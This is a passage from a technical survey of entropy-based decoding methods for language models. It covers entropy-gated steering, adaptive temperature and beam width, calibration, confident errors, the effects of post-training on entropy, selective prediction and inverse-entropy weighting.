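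An entropy weight also limits how far many small pushes move the text from what the base model would have written. In the decisive example, the KL divergence at β = 1 is 0.017 nats per step, or about 1.7 nats over a hundred such steps. Setting β = H reduces that total to 0.02 nats. In the open example, it raises the divergence from 0.12 to 0.22 nats per step, because the entropy is above 1 nat. Measuring entropy in bits would make every push 44% stronger. The rule therefore needs its own multiplier, β = β₀H, and comparing it with a fixed β means little unless both are tuned.

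The entropy in the formula should come from the base distribution, since steering itself changes entropy. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring More to Solve More*, prove a general result about this in their work on text diffusion models, which refine many tokens at once. For a small β, entropy changes at the rate

dH/dβ = −Cov(log p, r)

where the covariance weights each token by its probability. If the guide gives one token a score of 1 and the rest 0, the right-hand side becomes −q(log q + H). Steering towards a token therefore raises entropy if the token's probability is below exp(−H), which is 1 divided by the effective number of candidates. The second candidate is far below that level in the decisive example (0.018 against 0.86) and slightly above it in the open one (0.285 against 0.26). This is how the entropy rebound described in the previous section begins.

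### Three ways to grade the strength

Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, combine a gate with a graded strength. Their aim is to write as a particular person would, for instance to produce the headline that a given journalist might have chosen. The guide is a network of only 2.8 million parameters that reads the base model's hidden states for the task, the user's history and the answer. They trained it to predict how closely an answer would match what the user really wrote. When entropy exceeds a threshold τ, the method does the following:

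1. It computes the gradient g of the guide's score with respect to the hidden state, which is the direction in which a small change would raise the score fastest.
2. It multiplies g by the base model's output matrix W, which gives the change in the logits that a step along g would cause.
3. It adds αWg to the logits and takes the top token.

The strength α grows in a straight line from zero at the threshold:

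α = α₀ (H − τ)/(H_max − τ)

and stays at α₀ once entropy passes H_max. Ma and colleagues use τ = 1, H_max = 8 and α₀ = 5. This makes α zero in the decisive example and 0.245 in the open one, just 5% of the maximum. Half strength requires 4.5 nats, equivalent to a choice among 90 equally likely tokens. The base model's average entropy was between 0.19 and 0.92 nats on these tasks, so most of the pushes were probably gentle ones.

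They tested the method with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on nine datasets, scoring each answer by its word overlap with the user's own text (ROUGE-L). On short texts and long answers, one guided answer scored about as well as the best of two to four sampled answers. On explanations of product recommendations, it scored about as well as the best of one or two. Results varied a lot between datasets. The guided answer beat the best of 64 samples on rewritten tweets but did worse than a single sample on news headlines.

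It isn't clear how much of this comes from the steering. The guided answers used greedy decoding, while the samples used a temperature of 1, and greedy decoding alone could explain some of the difference. Tests with other settings add to the doubt. When Ma and colleagues raised the threshold from 1 to 4 nats, so that the guide acted much less often, scores rose on four datasets and fell on five. When they cut α₀ from 5 to 1, scores stayed the same or rose on eight of the nine. No setting changed any dataset's score by more than about 0.005. They take this as a sign that the method needs no tuning, but if the steering were responsible for much of the improvement, weakening it this far should have lowered the scores noticeably.

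Entropy can also set a ceiling on a strength that comes from another signal. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Where It Matters*, work on models that describe images and sometimes mention objects that aren't there. They add a vector to the model's hidden states that makes it rely more on the image. The proposed strength at each step depends on the KL divergence between the next-token distributions with and without the image. It is high for a word like "dog" if the image made that word likely, and low for "the". The cap is

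λ_cap = λ_min + (λ_max − λ_min) · sigmoid((H̄ − b)/s)

where H̄ is the entropy in standard deviations above or below its average, b and s set the position and steepness of the curve, and sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The method uses the cap or the proposed strength, whichever is smaller. The strength ranges from 0 to 1.5. If b were 0 and s were 1, the cap would be 0.75 at average entropy, 0.18 at two standard deviations below and 1.32 at two above. High entropy permits strong steering here but never causes it.

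Varying the strength clearly helped. The table gives results on AMBER, a test of image descriptions. Coverage is the share of an image's objects that the description mentions.

| Model | Measure | No steering | Fixed strength | Varying strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Descriptions with a hallucination | 36.4% | 28.1% | 19.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Coverage | 50.3% | 44.5% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Descriptions with a hallucination | 29.0% | 20.0% | 16.7% |
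| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Coverage | 51.6% | 48.9% | 51.2% |

A fixed strength reduced hallucinations partly by reducing coverage, and the varying strength restored coverage to nearly its original level or above it. But these scores are little evidence about entropy, because Zhang and colleagues by default replaced it in the cap with a measure based on the margin between the leading candidates, and they never tested removing the cap while keeping the image signal. Running the model with and without the image also doubles the time per token.

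The looped-transformer method multiplies a maximum steering strength by 1 minus the margin, which is the gap between the two highest probabilities. In the open example, it applies 94% of the maximum, while the rule for personalised writing applies 5%. Methods that steer more as uncertainty grows can therefore steer by very different amounts on the same example.

Liu and colleagues compared this rule with a fixed strength on many tasks. On multiple-choice tests, the varying strength had a higher average in six of seven model settings, by 0.01 to 0.47 points, and a lower average in the other, by 0.29 points. On programming tests, it scored higher in three of five settings and lower in the other two, by 1.4 and 0.01 points.

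Large fixed strengths are much riskier when a model writes text than when it scores answers, because every altered token affects all the later ones. Multiple-choice accuracy peaked near a strength of 0.5, but text generation worked best between 0.2 and 0.3. At a strength of 1, a model with 1.4 billion parameters lost 20 points on the GSM8K school mathematics problems and 22 on the HumanEval programming problems.

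Liu and colleagues argue that varying the strength prevents this sort of overshoot, but their breakdown of ARC-Challenge only partly supports this. Doubling a fixed strength from 0.5 to 1 reduced the gain in the closest fifth of questions from 6.4 to 3.9 points for one model and from 7.3 to 5.1 for another. The margin rule applies almost its full strength to those same questions, so it can stop a large maximum strength from overturning clear decisions but not from pushing too hard on close ones.

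### Temperature that follows entropy

A decoder can also raise the temperature as entropy rises, which requires no guide. This is meant to avoid stray tokens where entropy is low and add variety where it is high. Dividing the logits by T is equivalent to tilting the distribution with the logits as the guide's scores and β = 1/T − 1. When T is above 1, β is negative, so the tilt shifts probability toward tokens the model ranks lower, but never enough to change the ranking.

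One simple rule moves the temperature in a straight line between two limits:

T = T_min + (T_max − T_min) · H/log k

with H measured at a temperature of 1. For limits of 0.5 and 1.5, T is 0.61 in the decisive example and 1.47 in the open one. Compared with ordinary sampling at T = 1, the chance of drawing something other than the leading token falls from 2.7% to 0.16% in the decisive example. In the open example it rises only from 65% to 68%, because that distribution was almost flat to begin with.

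So this rule has most of its effect at confident steps, and its main benefit is reliability. Over a hundred steps like the decisive one, the chance of at least one departure from the leading token drops from 93% to 15%. This helps in arithmetic or code, but when the model is confident in a wrong token, it will almost never pick another.

A decoder that samples from the full vocabulary also needs a filter such as top-k, so that the extra variety stays among sensible words. This variety can help, within limits. In the two-temperature experiment described earlier, moderately raising the temperature at high-entropy steps improved a model's scores on competition mathematics.

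### Searching more widely at uncertain steps

With steering or temperature, the decoder still commits to one token at each step. Beam search postpones that choice by keeping several partial texts. It extends each one and retains those with the highest total log-probability. Ordinary beam search keeps the same width throughout, so it uses as much computation to finish a word as to choose how to solve a problem.

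Evans, Ganesh and Ardon (2026), in *Entropy-informed Decoding*, make the number of branches depend on entropy. Their method, EDEN, extends each partial text with its B most probable next tokens, where

B = max(1, ⌊B_max · H/log |V|⌋)

|V| is the size of the vocabulary, and the brackets mean rounding down. EDEN keeps at most B_max partial texts. It also drops any text that could not beat the best score so far even if all its remaining tokens had a probability of 1.

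The number of branches depends heavily on the divisor. With B_max = 5 and the four candidates of the worked examples as the whole vocabulary, EDEN would follow one branch in the decisive example and four in the open one. Dividing by the logarithm of 150,000 instead would leave one branch in both. A second branch would then require at least 4.8 nats of entropy, or 118 effective candidates. Few steps are that uncertain, but a handful can make the search much wider because a new branch can survive for the rest of the text.

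Evans and colleagues also apply EDEN to the top 20 log-probabilities that some commercial interfaces return. Dividing the entropy by log 20 lowers the entropy needed for a second branch to 1.2 nats, so the same model would branch far more readily than with the full vocabulary. In a simulation of this restricted access, EDEN still did better than greedy decoding and top-k sampling.

The table shows accuracy for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Beam search with a width of 3 used 1,200 expansions per problem, where an expansion adds one token to one partial text.

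| Test | Greedy | Majority vote of 5 | Beam search | EDEN | EDEN's expansions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 73.5% | 78.7% | 81.5% | 80.5% | 598 |
| MATH 500 (harder mathematics) | 27.4% | 30.8% | 29.2% | 32.8% | 840 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 27.0% | 19.6% | 28.8% | 31.3% | 965 |
| SciBench (science) | 4.9% | 4.1% | 6.9% | 7.4% | 1,018 |

Where EDEN scores higher than beam search, the difference is smaller than the margin of error, so the two are best regarded as equally accurate. EDEN does need less computation. It used half as many expansions as beam search on the easiest test, but only 15% fewer on the hardest, where the model was uncertain more often. Running time falls by less than the number of expansions, because graphics processors handle a search of constant width more efficiently than one whose width keeps changing.

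Evans and colleagues also offer a proof that widths rising with entropy beat any fixed width that uses the same total computation. Their explicit bound on the cost of wrong choices is proportional to

Σ exp(−c m Δ²)

summed over the steps, where m is the computation spent at a step, c is a constant and Δ is a lower limit on how much better the best token is than its rivals. This bound doesn't favour a varying width. The exponential is convex in m, so for a given total the sum is smallest when every step gets the same amount.

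The advantage has to come from a separate claim, that the best token's lead shrinks as entropy rises. Part of this claim is certainly true. Entropy is the average surprisal, and the most probable token has the lowest surprisal, so its probability is at least exp(−H). Its lead over the next token is therefore at least −log(exp(H) − 1) in logits. In the decisive example, this lower bound is 1.85 and the actual lead is 4.

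Above log 2, or 0.69 nats, the guarantee is negative and therefore uninformative. The lead can then grow with entropy. In the earlier comparison, the distribution with one leader and three weaker rivals had both higher entropy and a larger lead than the even split between two tokens. The argument is a good reason to search narrowly when entropy is low, but not to widen the search with every further increase in entropy.

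*Think Twice Before You Write* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looks for uncertain steps only after the model has finished an answer. The method cuts the answer just before each of its highest-entropy tokens and stores the resulting openings in a pool. It then draws an opening, adds the most probable next token, and lets the model complete the answer by ordinary sampling. If the original token was already the most probable one, the new answer can differ from the original only after that token.

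Llama-3.1-8B improved from 84.2% to 99.6% on GSM8K and from 45% to 97.5% on 40 problems from the AMC, an American mathematics competition. These figures aren't a fair comparison, because almost any method improves when it can keep trying until it is right. The method checks finished answers for correctness, and He and colleagues count how many attempts each problem took until one succeeded, which was up to 23.

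A better test is their control, which restarts from a random token under the same limits. They ran it on versions of the problems with altered numbers:

| Model and test | First attempt | Restart at random tokens | Restart at high-entropy tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 75.3% | 85.3% | 99.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AMC | 42.7% | 92.7% | 98.3% |
| GPT-4o, GSM8K | 79.5% | 94.5% | 99.4% |
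| GPT-4o, AMC | 43.2% | 87.6% | 91.9% |

Using entropy to choose where to restart added between 4 and 14 points. On the AMC problems, Llama gained 50 points from restarting anywhere and under 6 more from choosing the place by entropy. High-entropy restarts were also faster in every case. On GSM8K, for example, Llama took 38 seconds per problem instead of 95. He and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not branch at the critical step when the model is confidently wrong.

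### The entropy of what comes next

Every rule so far uses the entropy of the current step, which is a single number shared by all the candidates. It can set how strongly something else acts, but it can't favour one token over another. Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, instead estimate how uncertain the text would be after each candidate. Their method, EPIC, samples from

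q′(v) ∝ q(v) exp(−α F(v))

where F(v) is the entropy of the next several tokens if the model chooses v. This is the exponential tilt again, with future entropy as the guide. Suppose two candidates each have a probability of 0.5, and that F is 2 nats after one and 12 nats after the other. With α = 0.1, their probabilities become 0.73 and 0.27. A rule based on the current step would have seen only an even choice with an entropy of 0.69 nats.

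Ahmed and Singh want the model's text to be about as unpredictable as human writing. Text with low entropy over a long stretch tends to be repetitive, and text with very high entropy tends to be gibberish. A model can predict each human-written word well and still drift from the human level of entropy when it writes at length, because small errors accumulate.

They choose α to make a sample of real text as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log q′(v) over that text. The derivative of this average with respect to α is

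(average F in the real text) − (average F under q′)

and the second derivative is the average variance of F under q′, by the same calculation that began this section. A variance is never negative, so the curve has a single lowest point (unless F never differs between candidates), and a bisection search will find it. At that point the model's average future entropy equals that of the real text. The fit can't be worse than the original model's, because α = 0 was one of the options.

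Matching the average achieves less than Ahmed and Singh suggest when they say EPIC reduces the weight of both repetitive and incoherent continuations. One value of α can't penalise both, because a positive α always favours lower future entropy and a negative α always favours higher. If a model is repetitive in some places and incoherent in others, the two errors could cancel in the average and leave α near zero.

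The other difficulty is that computing F for every candidate would take at least one run of the model per token in the vocabulary, at every step. EPIC avoids most of this computation with the Gumbel-max trick, which samples by adding random noise to each logit and picking the token with the largest total. EPIC subtracts αF(v) from each total before picking. Since F has known upper and lower limits, EPIC can rule out any token that could not have the largest total even with the most favourable value of F, which leaves only a handful to evaluate. The sample still follows q′ exactly if the values of F are exact.

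Ahmed and Singh compared EPIC with top-k, top-p and a similar filter called min-p. Language models acting as judges preferred EPIC's creative writing and news summaries, and EPIC also solved more GSM8K problems. Its stories were also more varied, which is an advantage over search. Ahmed and Singh note that people's ratings of text rise with its probability up to a point, then fall. A method such as EDEN, which looks for the most probable text, is therefore a more natural choice for problems with one right answer than for fiction.

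## When a low-entropy distribution is wrong

Entropy gates, and most rules that vary the strength of steering, rely on the base model when its entropy is low. This is safe only if the model's low-entropy predictions are usually right. Entropy alone can't show whether they are, because it measures only how concentrated the distribution is. Low entropy is evidence that a prediction is right only to the extent that the model is calibrated, meaning that the probabilities it assigns match how often it is right.

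### Calibration

When a calibrated model gives its answers a probability of 0.8, about 80% of them are right. The usual measure of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE), which Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, define as

ECE = Σ (n/N) |a − c|

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The answers are sorted into bins by confidence, and the absolute difference between each bin's accuracy and average confidence is weighted by the bin's share of the answers. Suppose a model answers 60 questions with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 45 right, then answers 40 with a confidence of 0.6 and gets 24 right. The gap is 0.15 in the first bin and zero in the second, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09.

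If a model were calibrated, low entropy would guarantee a minimum accuracy, because the leading token's probability is at least exp(−H) when the entropy is H nats. At the decisive example's entropy of 0.146 nats, its leading token would be right at least 86% of the time. Low entropy doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy if the model is uncalibrated.

A model whose probabilities perfectly match its training text can still give a false claim a high probability. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting existing text, so the model learns how often people write something, which can differ from how often it is true. If nine writers in ten repeat a misconception, an ideal predictor gives it a probability of 0.9. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes this problem in a system that looks up documents when the model is uncertain. The paper finds that wrong answers generally have higher entropy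 than right ones, but that common misconceptions have low entropy, so the system skips the lookup.

Poor calibration is sometimes easy to correct. If a model is equally overconfident everywhere, wrong answers still have higher entropy than right ones, and a developer only has to move the threshold. But no threshold helps when right and wrong answers have the same entropy. AUROC, also used in the earlier tests of semantic entropy, measures how well entropy separates them. It is the chance that a wrong answer has higher entropy than a right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

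### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

A model can be confidently wrong because it learned a false fact. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, excluded this explanation by looking only at questions the model could answer:

1. They asked each question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at a temperature of 0.5, and kept those the model consistently answered correctly.
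2. They asked the question again after a short passage of extra text and collected the wrong answers.
3. They measured how certain the model was of each wrong answer.

One passage was a child's request for help with a school project. The other, which contained deliberate spelling mistakes, described two students, Alice and Bob, who only needed to pass a test. The questions came from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two sets of factual questions. The models were Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each in base and instruction-tuned versions, and the base version of Gemma 2 27B.

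Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two highest probabilities at that token, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they took equal numbers of right and wrong answers and chose the threshold that minimised the number of wrong answers classed as certain plus the number of right answers classed as uncertain. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were still classed as certain.

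Because the threshold was the best available, that range shows how many errors even a well-chosen cut-off misses, but the model was not necessarily nearly sure each time. For the base version of Mistral, the threshold on the first token's probability was 0.5, and at that probability the entropy over four candidates can still exceed 1 nat. The instruction-tuned version is more troubling, since about 20% of its wrong answers had a first-token probability of 0.9 or more. At those probabilities, the entropy over four candidates is at most 0.43 nats, so a gate set at 1 nat would have missed these errors.

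These errors recurred on the same questions more often than expected by chance. For Llama on TriviaQA, 27% of the questions that produced a high-certainty error under at least one of the two passages did so under both, compared with about 4% for randomly chosen sets of wrong answers of the same size.

The Alice and Bob passage almost encourages mistakes, so *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ordinary requests have the same effect. It used 56 realistic prompts in seven groups, including requests for help and plain instructions to be accurate. Human annotators rated the prompts as neutral. The models, certainty measures, threshold rule and test of whether a model could answer were the same as before. Between 9% and 43% of the errors were highly certain, depending on the model, dataset and measure.

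The 9–43% is a share of the errors on questions the model could answer, and such errors were uncommon. Mistral's base version got about 5% of these questions wrong on TriviaQA and 9% on Natural Questions. Of those errors, 18% and 40%, respectively, counted as certain by first-token probability. Multiplying these rates gives confident errors on roughly 1% and 4% of the questions Mistral could answer, although the error rates come from a subset of the prompts. These estimates exclude confident errors on questions the model couldn't answer.

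Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues also checked that the model had the knowledge. They shifted its hidden states in a direction associated with correct answers, which supplies no new facts. This corrected 13–21% of the errors on questions the model could answer, but only 5–7% of the errors on other questions.

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, show one way a model can assign substantial probability to the right answer and still give a wrong one. On a question whose answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral, a model split about half its probability among "Saint", "St" and "C", the first tokens of three accepted names. The most probable of these had 0.24, but the wrong token "Mos" had 0.31, so greedy decoding picked it. Among instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, 16–47% of wrong answers came with a probability of at least 0.2 on the first tokens of the right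 answer, and this share rose with model size.

### How post-training changes entropy

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on example answers and then train it on preferences or automatically checked rewards. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) measured an average token entropy of 1.175 nats in the base model, 1.055 after fine-tuning on examples, and 0.776 after direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The effective number of candidate tokens fell from 3.2 to 2.2 between the first and last of these measurements.

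Reinforcement learning can also lower entropy. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) reports that the entropy of a response's first token fell steadily during training on a reward model's scores. In *CARE-RFT* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the average token entropy of a small Qwen model almost to zero.

Lower entropy often comes without a matching rise in accuracy. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) summarises several earlier studies as showing that pretrained models are generally well calibrated at predicting the next token and that post-training significantly degrades this calibration. It also finds that instruction-tuned models are overconfident when they assess their own answers.

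Ma, Wen and colleagues tracked confidence while training Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers. On AIME 2024, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its accuracy also improved, but by less than its confidence. A version of ECE that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

Ma, Wen and colleagues trace this to the reward. Expected accuracy is the total probability of the correct answers, so a policy that spreads all its probability over several correct answers scores as well as one that puts it all on a single correct answer. Their claim that only the second kind of policy maximises expected accuracy is therefore too strong. A simpler example explains the overconfidence better. Suppose that on a certain kind of problem, method A gives the right answer 60% of the time and method B gives it the other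 40%, and the model can't tell which case it faces. A calibrated model would choose A with probability 0.6 and be right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. Always choosing A is right 60% of the time. The reward therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1 and the entropy towards zero, even though A is still wrong in 40% of cases.

Test scores create the same incentive. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

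Training can limit this miscalibration. Ma, Wen and colleagues have the model state its confidence after each answer and reward that statement separately from the answer. Across five mathematics benchmarks, this cut Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.435 to 0.128 and matched the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning. But it calibrates a number that the model writes after answering, so it doesn't help a gate that reads token probabilities during generation. *CARE-RFT* is more relevant to gates because it limits how far training moves the model from its base version. The strictest limit kept entropy well above zero and gave an ECE of 0.125, while a looser one allowed better reasoning.

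Yeom and colleagues found that model size also affects confidence in wrong answers, but only after instruction tuning. They examined cases where the model began a wrong answer despite giving the right one a probability of at least 0.2. In instruction-tuned Qwen models, the average probability of the wrong token rose from 0.31 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.57 at 72 billion. In base models it stayed near 0.3 at every size. Yeom and colleagues conclude that the same sharpening produces both confident right answers and confident wrong ones. However, their selection rule excludes the most confident errors. It limits the sample to steps with an entropy of at least 0.5 nats, where a gate with a lower threshold would still open.

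A gate with a threshold tuned on a base model will therefore open too rarely on the post-trained version, even if most of the highest-entropy positions stay the same, as they did in the reinforcement learning experiment described earlier.

### Answering only when uncertainty is low

Selective prediction is the plainest test of whether low entropy deserves trust. The system answers when its uncertainty is below a threshold and otherwise declines. Bayes' rule gives the odds that an accepted answer is wrong:

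odds(wrong, if accepted) = odds(wrong) × P(accepted, if wrong)/P(accepted, if right)

Suppose 20% of a model's answers are wrong, and an entropy threshold accepts 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. The odds that an answer is wrong fall from 0.25 among all answers to 0.0625 among accepted ones, so about 6% of the accepted answers are wrong. To reduce that to 1%, the acceptance rate for wrong answers divided by the rate for right answers would have to fall from 0.25 to about 0.04. A stricter threshold lowers this ratio only if it removes a larger share of the accepted wrong answers than of the accepted right ones.

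Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues tested this in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), using four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 questions from each of three datasets: TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical research) and MedicalQA (medical examinations). For each target error rate between 5% and 30%, they chose a threshold on one set of questions and measured the actual error rate on another.

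"Entropy" here refers broadly to three signals. The first was the average surprisal of the answer's tokens, which is the closest of the three to token entropy. The second was semantic entropy over ten sampled answers, and the third was a small classifier trained to predict semantic entropy from hidden states.

With Ministral 8B on BioASQ, none of these signals could bring the error rate below 15% while the model still answered a useful share of the questions. With Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA, many answers had a semantic entropy of exactly zero, some right and some wrong. Zero means that all ten samples had the same meaning, so no semantic entropy threshold can separate the right answers in this group from the wrong ones.

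Phillips and colleagues then added a correctness probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's hidden state before it answers to predict whether the answer will be right. They trained it on answers already marked right or wrong. The table averages their results over the four models. The last two columns show how far the actual error rate was from the target, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Signal | AUROC alone | AUROC with probe | Miss alone | Miss with probe |
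|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Surprisal | 0.65 | 0.81 | 19 | 6 |
| TriviaQA | Semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.84 | 8 | 5 |
| BioASQ | Surprisal | 0.66 | 0.73 | 28 | 16 |
| BioASQ | Semantic entropy | 0.76 | 0.74 | 11 | 16 |
| MedicalQA | Surprisal | 0.62 | 0.66 | 55 | 53 |
| MedicalQA | Semantic entropy | 0.70 | 0.69 | 41 | 49 |

The probe greatly improved the signal that takes little compute on TriviaQA and BioASQ. Adding the probe to semantic entropy lowered the AUROC in 7 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, although Phillips and colleagues describe the gains in AUROC as consistent. Each test set had about 150 questions, so many of the smaller differences could be chance. On MedicalQA the models answered at most 23% of questions correctly, which left few correct answers to detect.

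Other methods that combine uncertainty signals also have difficulty with low-entropy errors. *Integrating Local and Global Entropy for Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs* (2026) also uses hidden states to detect wrong answers whose token entropy is low throughout. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) combines token probabilities with semantic entropy over several samples, and finds that errors the model repeats confidently are still hard to identify.

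### When wrong answers have lower entropy

Entropy is misleading on some kinds of question. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, asked four instruction-tuned models 100 factual questions and 100 questions with no true answer, such as ones about invented people or diseases. Overall, entropy separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.757. But on questions about citations the signal reversed, and fabricated references had lower entropy than real ones.

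Mason and Anand argue that a model can fluently produce a citation like "Smith et al., 2024" because the format is familiar and nothing constrains the content. A real reference requires a particular author, title and year, which the model may recall only weakly. They recommend looking citations up in a database instead. This result also weakens their theoretical argument that ordinary training can't teach a model to be confident while producing wrong tokens.

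A model trained to decline unanswerable questions produces "I don't know" with low entropy, because training has made the phrase predictable. Entropy then can't distinguish the refusal from a confidently stated fact. This is harmless if the refusal is justified, since a gate should leave it alone, but it is a problem if the model could have answered the question, or if a decoder combines several models and gives the most weight to the one with the lowest entropy.

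Liu found that wrong answers tended to have lower entropy than correct ones in 12 of the 24 categories of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The AUROC in those categories was 0.395. In the other 12, wrong answers tended to have higher entropy, and the AUROC was 0.658. The two effects nearly cancelled over the whole set, leaving an AUROC of 0.52. Each category had only about 14 answers, so some of the individual reversals may be due to chance.

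A model that is biased towards one answer can also have low entropy when it is wrong. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested a model that answers yes-or-no questions about images. On the POPE test, the model was more confident when it said yes, whether or not yes was right. A false yes was therefore more likely when entropy was low, and using entropy to detect one gave an AUROC of 0.392. On HallusionBench, a harder test where this bias mattered less, the AUROC was 0.726.

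### The case for using entropy anyway

Entropy is still informative on average, and Mason and Anand report that exporting it takes only about 2.4% of the computation. They also measured how much it helps someone who can check only some of a model's outputs. The four models were right 75.8% of the time without checks. The table shows accuracy after checking different shares of the outputs. The first row is a calculation that assumes every check corrects any error it finds.

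| How outputs are chosen for checking | 10% checked | 20% checked | 30% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 78.2% | 80.6% | 83.1% |
| By length | 79.2% | 82.8% | 87.6% |
| By entropy | 81.7% | 86.7% | 90.2% |
| By entropy, with lookup for citations | 81.1% | 87.7% | 91.8% |

Using entropy to choose which 30% of outputs to check removed about 60% of the errors, twice as many as checking a random 30% would. Entropy also predicted errors in five other models with up to 671 billion parameters, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.88 using only the top five log-probabilities. The models' stated confidence was a much worse predictor and tended to be higher when they were making things up, with an AUROC of 0.28 to 0.36.

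Entropy also predicts accuracy well in mathematics. Liu tested a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters on 500 GSM8K problems, and it solved 84.4% of them. It solved 93.2% of the half where its entropy was lowest. Answer length was an even better predictor, because harder problems tend to have longer answers. The model solved 96.0% of the half with the shortest answers. But length is known only once the answer is finished, which is too late to use it for steering.

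Using entropy to choose which outputs to check is less risky than using it to gate steering. A reviewer who misses a confident error is no worse off than without the signal, but a gate that replaces constant steering turns the steering off at those errors.

Gating also requires entropy to be informative at a single step, and the evidence for this is weaker. Yeom and colleagues examined 500 full-sentence responses from a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. On average, entropy peaked where the answer itself began and was higher in wrong responses than in right ones, but the two groups overlapped heavily. The start of the answer was the highest-entropy step in only 20% of individual responses.

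## Giving more weight to the source with lower entropy

A decoder can sometimes draw on several sources for one choice, such as two models, a set of documents or repeated attempts at the same problem. Inverse-entropy weighting gives a source more influence as its entropy falls. The case for this is clearest when one source has a uniform distribution, which favors no token but still dilutes the other sources in an equal-weight average. Averaging the decisive example equally with a uniform distribution lowers the leading token's probability from 97% to 61%.

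Averaging already partly accounts for confidence, because a concentrated distribution affects the average more than a flat one. Suppose one source has the decisive distribution and several others have the open one in reverse order, so each slightly favours candidate 4. In an equal-weight average, six of them are needed to overturn the decisive source's choice. If each source instead casts one vote for its top candidate, two are enough, but if the votes are weighted by 1/H, ten are needed. Weights therefore matter most when a method uses only the votes and not the probabilities. They improve the result only if the more confident source is also the more accurate one.

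### Four formulas

Researchers write the weight in four ways:

- **1/H**, the plain inverse.
- **1/max(H, ε)**, where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the weight finite when H reaches zero.
- **exp(−bH)**, divided by its sum over the sources. This is a softmax of −bH, and b sets how strongly the weights favour low entropy.
- **log k − H**, the KL divergence from the uniform distribution.

The table shows the ratio of the lower-entropy source's weight to the other source's weight for three pairs of sources, with k = 4. The middle pair consists of the decisive and open examples.

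| Formula | 0.01 and 0.1 nats | 0.146 and 1.343 nats | 1.2 and 1.35 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/H, or 1/max(H, 10⁻¹⁰) | 10 | 9.2 | 1.1 |
| exp(−bH), b = 1 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| exp(−bH), b = 10 | 2.5 | 159,000 | 4.5 |
| log k − H | 1.1 | 29 | 5.1 |

The plain inverse, 1/H, depends on the ratio of the two entropies, so it separates confident sources sharply and barely distinguishes uncertain ones. The last formula, log k − H, does the opposite, and it is the only one that gives a uniform source no weight. In the average with a uniform distribution, 1/H restores the leading token's probability to 90%, and log k − H restores it to the full 97%.

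The softmax depends on the difference between the entropies, which can't exceed log k, so one source can never get more than k^b times the weight of another. The plain inverse has no such limit, and the next section covers the trouble this causes when an entropy is near zero. Switching from nats to bits doesn't change the relative weights under 1/H or log k − H, but in the softmax it has the same effect as raising b by 44%.

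### A guide that acts only when it is confident

Zhu and colleagues use log k − H to decide when a weak guide may overrule a strong base model. Their method is called TUSA, for Trust-based Uncertainty Sparse Alignment. The guide is the small accept-or-reject network described in the first section. It comes from an earlier system, MARA, which consults it at every token. At each step, TUSA does the following:

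1. It takes the base model's most probable token as the first candidate.
2. It divides the guide's two logits, for "accept" and "reject", by a temperature, usually about 1.1, applies the softmax and computes the guide's confidence, C = ln 2 − H.
3. It looks up a score S between 0 and 1 for how rare the candidate is in a large collection of documents. The score is a rescaled version of log(N/(1 + d)), where N is the number of documents and d is how many of them contain the token.
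4. It multiplies the two to get R = C × S, and compares R with α times the average R of the previous ten tokens.
5. If R is below that threshold, the candidate stands. Otherwise the guide's verdict counts, and after a rejection the base model's next most probable token goes through the same test.

The choice of formula matters for a guide whose entropy is usually close to the maximum. If the guide accepts a token with probability p = 0.6, its entropy H is 0.673 and its confidence C is 0.020. At p = 0.9, H is 0.325 and C is 0.368, 18 times as high, while the plain inverse 1/H only about doubles. Near an even split, C is about 2(p − 0.5)², so doubling the distance from 0.5 quadruples the confidence.

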